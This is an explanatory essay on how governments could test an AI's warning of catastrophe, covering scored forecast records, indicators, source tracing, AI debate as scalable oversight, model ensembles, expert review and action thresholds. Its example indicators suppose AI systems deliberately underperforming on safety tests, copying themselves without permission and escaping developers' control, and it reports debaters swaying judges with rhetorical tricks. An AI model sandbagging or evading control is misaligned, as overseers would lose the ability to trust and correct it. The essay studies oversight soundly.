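Other listeners move towards an alarming forecast. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people were present, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. One question was how likely AI was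 to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who did were mainly people who had previously heard less about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
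|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their answer, so it is very weak evidence that the talk made experts less worried. More notably, none of them became more worried. They may have heard the arguments before and made up their minds, or they may have seen flaws that newcomers missed.

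One finding counts against the first explanation. Before the talk, people who already knew these arguments well gave estimates no higher than the newcomers' estimates, and the gap between the groups appeared only afterwards. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, those who knew them well should have arrived with higher ones. Perhaps the effect of such talks fades, as the effect of AI persuasion did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend a talk with this title are already unusually worried.

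Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. They had listened to roughly an hour of discussion in which one of the survey's authors made the main case. An AI's warning might similarly have most effect on ministers who have thought least about the subject, while their specialist advisers hardly change their minds. If the cabinet was frightened and the advisers were unimpressed, a prime minister would need to know whether the advisers had found a mistake in the warning or had stopped listening.

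The audience's change of mind hardly mattered for deciding what to do. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% is already far above any plausible threshold for taking precautions, so going up to 70% should make little difference. Before the talk, 93% of the group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. But agreeing required no sacrifice, and Kestin and Soares did not ask what the audience would be willing to give up.

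## Procedures that could make an AI's warning credible

Governments would find an AI's warning easier to judge if they had decided beforehand how to do so. Forecasters, economists and AI safety researchers have suggested several procedures, most of which test either the AI or its argument. One binds the people who receive the warning.

### A record fixed before the outcomes

The simplest proposal is to make AI forecasters commit to their predictions in public. An outside body chooses the questions, every system submits its probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, and the body publishes all the scores. A developer then cannot advertise ten successes and omit forty failures. The National Hurricane Center provided a similar check on DeepMind's hurricane model by publishing forecast errors.

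The forecasts have to be made before the events, because tests on past events tend to leak the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down in 2024. Before the closure, people could have asked many questions about how the company would do in 2025. Someone writing questions afterwards from news reports will rarely think of them, so a question's existence can hint at its answer. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a round-up of 11 analyses, several claims that AI beats superforecasters rest on tests of this kind, which are too error-prone to show whether it does.

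ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events that have not happened yet, with 500 questions in each round. Dominus explains that a system must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that skipped questions count as forecasts of 50%, so a system gains little by avoiding hard ones. The Forecasting Research Institute makes new systems wait 50 days before it ranks them on the main leaderboard.

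But it accepts anonymous entries, which a developer could exploit. Suppose a company enters 20 versions of its system, none of them really better than the market price, and each has a 5% chance of looking better through luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will look better, and the company can then put its name to that one. When Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price they had been given, 442 were clearly worse, and none was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. A trustworthy record would therefore list every version a developer entered.

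Someone must also decide whether a predicted event happened. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has a forecasting tournament on Metaculus about events such as officials defying court orders. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that Metaculus mistakenly resolved a question about troop deployments as "yes", then annulled it and launched it again. The group's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) still shows annulled questions, with the date of each forecast, so readers can check them. Judges of an AI's warning would face harder cases, because "loss of control over AI" is much vaguer than a troop deployment.

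### Early signs that the warning is right

An AI's record of predicting elections and interest rates is little evidence of how well it predicts catastrophes, but a warning about the next five years often implies predictions about the next six months. An AI that expects systems to escape their developers' control might predict that within six months outside testers will catch a system deliberately underperforming on a safety test, the usual method of correcting this will fail, and a company will report a system copying itself without permission. Such predictions are useful for testing the warning if people who reject it would not make them.

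Suppose the ministers think it 2% likely that the AI understands the danger correctly. Each of the three events is 70% likely if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't, and all three happen. If the events are independent under each view, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | all three) = (0.7³ × 0.02) / (0.7³ × 0.02 + 0.2³ × 0.98) ≈ 0.47

This is the chance that the AI is right, not the chance of catastrophe, which even the AI puts at only 10%. If ministers averaged the AI's 10% and the experts' 0.3%, weighted by the chances that the AI is right or wrong, their estimate of the danger would rise from about 0.5% to 4.8%.

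The result depends heavily on whether the three events are independent. If a single leap in AI capability would cause all three, the second and third correct predictions add no evidence, and the 2% rises only to 6.7%. Failed predictions have to count as well. Two successes and a failure would raise the 2% to 8.6%, while three failures would cut it to 0.1%.

An AI that can choose its indicators afterwards will nearly always look good. Suppose its warning is wrong, but it has mentioned 20 events that each had a 20% chance of happening anyway. It still has a 79% chance of seeing at least three of them happen. The list of indicators should therefore be short and should go into the public record on the day of the warning. People who reject the warning should supply the 20% estimate, because the AI could make its successes look more impressive by understating the probability its critics would give.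 If the critics would really have said 50%, three successes would raise the probability that the warning is right from 2% to only about 5%.

The scenario *AI 2027* shows how hard it is to choose good indicators. It contained many predictions about 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a yearly survey that tracks a similar worldview, in which automating AI research with AI leads to a surge in capabilities and then to dangers for humanity.

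Making predictions that could fail was useful, but the 65% is hard to interpret, partly because the people who wrote the scenario also graded it. More importantly, a fast pace is evidence against the view that AI would stall, but many people already expect rapid progress without a catastrophe, and it gives them hardly any reason to change their minds. The ministers would learn more from indicators of whether people can still control the systems.

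### Reasoning that leads back to its sources

Indicators take months to check, but the ministers can examine the AI's argument at once if it is laid out in a way that lets them. A developer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, has proposed having many AIs work on one question as a research team. Some would divide the question into parts and others would investigate them, and the system would store each finding for use in later forecasts. A reader could open any conclusion to see the findings it rests on, then the sources behind those findings. The record would also include assumptions and unsuccessful searches for contrary evidence.

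The developer spent a few days building a rough version. It started from 12 broad questions about AI, such as whether the first superintelligent systems would have the goals their makers intended. AIs turned these into narrower questions with checkable answers. The developer picked 36 of them, had a model divide each into ten research questions, and ran the full research for five.

The developer gave the AIs 9 out of 10 for finding narrower questions that mattered, 7 for research and 6.5 for turning evidence into a forecast. A 5 meant the task would still need a lot of engineering. These scores are one person's impressions and don't measure the forecasts' accuracy.

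One of the mistakes was on a question about whether a leading AI company would confirm that a model had deliberately underperformed on a test without being prompted to. The forecasting model relied heavily on British government researchers having found no such case in roughly 3,000 transcripts, and neglected how more capable models might behave over the next two years. Its legible reasoning cited a traceable fact but drew a weak inference from it. The developer could see that weakness, which would have been impossible with a bare percentage.

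In a more independent test, Bright Line Watch compared three AI forecasters with the human crowd on Metaculus and read the AIs' explanations. The crowd gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post by the end of 2026. Two of the AIs gave 99% and 100%, because Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, had already filed to run for Congress. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes".

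One of the AIs cited a government contract that settled a second question in the same way. Two of them cited company mergers that led Metaculus to annul a third question, whose wording was faulty. But on four other questions, Bright Line Watch did not think the AIs' evidence met the criteria. One AI was 98% sure that a state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the crowd put the chance at 3%.

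The 98% and the 99% would have looked equally impressive without any explanation. People could tell them apart because the AIs named their evidence, which was public. Checking a warning that relied on a company's unpublished safety tests would require an inspector with the power to demand them.

### A second AI on the other side

Someone still has to notice what a well-sourced argument leaves out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested giving that job to another AI. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. They proposed this as a way to train AI, but the ministers could also use it to examine a warning. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

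The claim is most plausible when a large dispute can be narrowed to a small one. Suppose the AI says that 60 of 1,000 incident reports describe a loss of control, and its opponent says the number is lower. The opponent asks for the AI's count for each half of the reports. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single report, which an official can read.

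Irving and colleagues use this method for counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only fairly short calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time.

A forecast is harder to break down into claims that can be checked. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Two AIs could establish how many reports describe a loss of control and still disagree about whether those reports imply a 1% or 10% chance of catastrophe.

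Experiments with human judges are moderately encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Both studies compared debates between two AIs with sessions in which a single AI argued for one answer, and that answer was right about half the time. The table shows how often people were right before and after these debates and sessions.

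| Experiment | Two AIs debating | A single AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Adding an opponent especially helped people who were already right. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

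The judges in the second experiment started out worse than chance, so part of their larger gain could have come from dropping mistaken beliefs and guessing, which would have brought them to 50%. If judges are right 57.6% of the time whichever side is correct, they are only 1.4 times as likely to call a warning sound when it is sound as when it isn't (0.576 divided by 0.424). At 70.1% accuracy, the ratio would be 2.3.

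Panels of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate votes, giving more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. The ministers should therefore write down their verdicts before they talk to one another.

Debaters can also sway judges with tricks of presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early piece of information. These tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

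The researchers kept only tricks that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary bad arguments would probably have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates might find more effective tricks. An agency could limit the length of each statement and have an editor remove jargon before the judges read it, though the agency would then depend on the editor's honesty.

AI judges would be quicker, but debate does not reliably help them. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Debate may also work less well as the debaters get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate was the most successful, but all four became less successful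 as the stronger system improved.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which the AIs, instead of competing, work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check. This seems better suited to a forecast, because the ministers mainly need to know which fact or assumption explains the difference between 10% and 0.3%.

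### Several developers' systems, and markets between them

A second opinion should come from a different developer's system, although an opposing argument can come from the same developer's. Asking systems from several developers guards against one company's mistakes or motives. Because models' errors are strongly correlated, the agency needs to choose systems that differ.

The benefit of a mixed group follows from an identity about averages:

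squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose two models forecast a 30% and a 10% chance of an event, and it does not happen. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Their average forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.04. The reduction of 0.01 comes entirely from their disagreement. Averaging two forecasts of 20% would not have reduced the error.

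Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out would have lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where constant guesses of 50% score 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini would have lowered the score by less than 0.1.

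The researchers, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so its advantage may be smaller on new questions. Their method also prevents any combined forecast from falling below 5%. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but it would raise the experts' 0.3% chance of catastrophe to 5%. An agency that receives a combined forecast should ask whether a similar limit was applied.

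Models can also disagree without being independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not just a wide spread of estimates. It cites an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people, though on only 31 questions.

A prediction market could also combine AIs' forecasts, since a system that knew something the others didn't could profit by trading on it. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders separate clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, then let them trade. In the two easier versions, the typical market price implied a probability of nearly 100% for the right answer. The figure fell to 73% in a harder version and to 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest, where traders had to work out what the others were inferring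 from one another's trades.

Newer models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest. Markets that would have put a high probability on the wrong answer now tended to settle near 50%, which is at least less misleading. Letting the AIs send public messages made no difference, and they usually withheld information.

Such a market helps only if the traders know different things. AIs that have all read the same public reports about AI risk have little separate information to combine. A market would be more valuable if one AI had seen a laboratory's safety test results and another had seen intelligence reports, because the price could reflect both without making either public. Traders would still need short-term questions to bet on, such as whether the three indicators will occur, because nobody can count on collecting a bet on catastrophe.

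### Experts who test the system and sign

Under one proposal, a group of named experts, who unlike an AI have reputations to lose, would spend some weeks testing the system. They might remove a key document to see whether the forecast changes, or add a false report to see whether the AI notices. Each would then publicly sign the warning or decline to. Officials would know whom to question, and the public would have a human judgement, which it tends to trust more than a machine's.

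An expert's signature on an AI's warning is stronger evidence that the warning is sound if the expert rarely signs unsound ones. If experts would sign 80% of sound warnings and 20% of unsound ones, their support has a likelihood ratio of 4. If they would instead sign 60% of unsound ones, perhaps because a worried sponsor chose them, the ratio falls to 1.3. Publishing the experts' refusals would help outsiders judge how selective they are.

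The best precedent is in hurricane forecasting, where specialists tested DeepMind's model before letting it influence their agency's warnings. But experts on AI catastrophes would not get the quick feedback that hurricane forecasters get, and they may have a persistent bias that nobody has measured.

Sometimes such a bias is measurable. Bright Line Watch found that political scientists' forecasts about threats to American democracy had been too pessimistic, so it adjusts their new forecasts to match how often such events have occurred. In July 2026 the adjusted forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede, while the median AI forecast was 37%. An agency could likewise record its experts' forecasts on nearer-term questions about AI and correct for any bias it found.

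Experts can also lose their independence without noticing. Spiro points out that AI introduces a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same authoritative source. Ten experts who each asked the same chatbot how to assess the warning might produce similar reports. The agency should have the experts record a first estimate before they consult any AI, including the one under test.

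### Thresholds agreed before any warning

All these procedures improve the evidence, but people can still reject a forecast they dislike, as Scott Alexander did with the forecasts about a US–Chinese treaty. A government could guard against this by deciding in advance which sources it will count as evidence and what it will do at each level of danger.

The cost and loss rule provides a way to set the levels. In this example, a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and each measure adds to the ones above it:

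| Measure | Extra cost | Extra share of the danger removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the leading laboratories | 0.08 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Suspend the riskiest projects for six months | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Halt the whole industry for several years | 5 | 20% | 25% |

With these invented figures, even ministers who fully accepted the 10% would suspend the riskiest projects but not halt the industry. Both sides could agree to such a rule before they knew whose interests a particular warning would hurt. A minister who follows a published rule is also less exposed to blame than one who acts on a hunch.

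Once everyone knows that an estimate of 2% triggers a suspension, a company has a reason to argue for 1.9% and an activist for 2.1%. The agency could require an estimate to stay above the threshold at two successive reviews, but this would slow its response. A later government might also ignore the rule when it became expensive to follow. There is little evidence that governments would keep such a promise about AI, and a law that made the cheaper measures automatic would probably be more reliable than a statement of intent.

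### One agency and one warning

Suppose a national risk agency adopted all these procedures two years ago and now receives the warning of a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. On the first day, staff look up the AI's record. An outside body has scored its forecasts on hundreds of ordinary questions, and it does about as well as superforecasters, though most of the scores belong to an earlier version. The agency decides that the AI is a competent forecaster but only 2% likely to be right about this danger, and therefore puts the chance of catastrophe at about 0.5%.

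That is already above the 0.4% threshold for inspections, so the agency sends inspectors to the laboratories. It also registers the warning, the three indicators and the critics' probabilities with the outside body.

Over the next few days, staff pick ten of the AI's claims at random, trace them to their sources and find one minor error. A second developer's AI argues the other side in short statements, and a panel of officials, voting separately, decides that the warning has the better case. Three more systems give figures between 6% and 12%, but the agency gives these little weight because all three cite the same two reports.

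After three weeks, most of the experts sign. Because they and the panel have considered much the same evidence, the agency counts the two results as one, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The chance that the AI is right rises from 2% to 7.5%, and the estimated danger rises to about 1.0%, which is still too low for a suspension.

The first indicator appears in the second month, when outside testers catch a system deliberately failing a safety test. The chance that the AI is right rises to 22% and the estimated danger to 2.5%. The agency suspends the riskiest projects once a second review confirms the figure. If no such case had appeared by the indicator's deadline, the estimated danger would have fallen to 0.6%, and only the inspections would have continued.

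An agency that had made no preparations would need much longer. These times are rough guesses:

| Step | Prepared in advance | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scored record | Minutes to look up | Years |
| Indicators | A day to register, months to observe | Weeks to agree on, months to observe |
| Tracing sources | Days | Weeks, if the AI kept no record of its sources |
| Debate before a panel | Two or three days | Two weeks |
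| Other developers' systems | Hours | Hours |
| Expert tests and signatures | Three weeks | Several months |
| Thresholds for action | Already in force | Months of argument |

Now suppose the AI says the danger is greatest in the coming week. The agency cannot wait for indicators or for the experts to finish. It still has the record and the thresholds, and within three days it can check sources, hold a debate and question other systems. Its estimate will probably be between 0.5% and 1%, below the 2% needed for a six-month suspension.

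A much shorter suspension may still be justified. If six months would cost 1 unit, a week would cost about 0.04. If most of the danger falls in that week and a suspension would remove half of it, the threshold is 0.04 / (0.5 × 100), or about 0.1%. The agency could therefore stop the riskiest projects for seven days while it continued its checks. It would need to limit how often it did this, because a source that issued an urgent warning every week could otherwise keep the projects closed all year.
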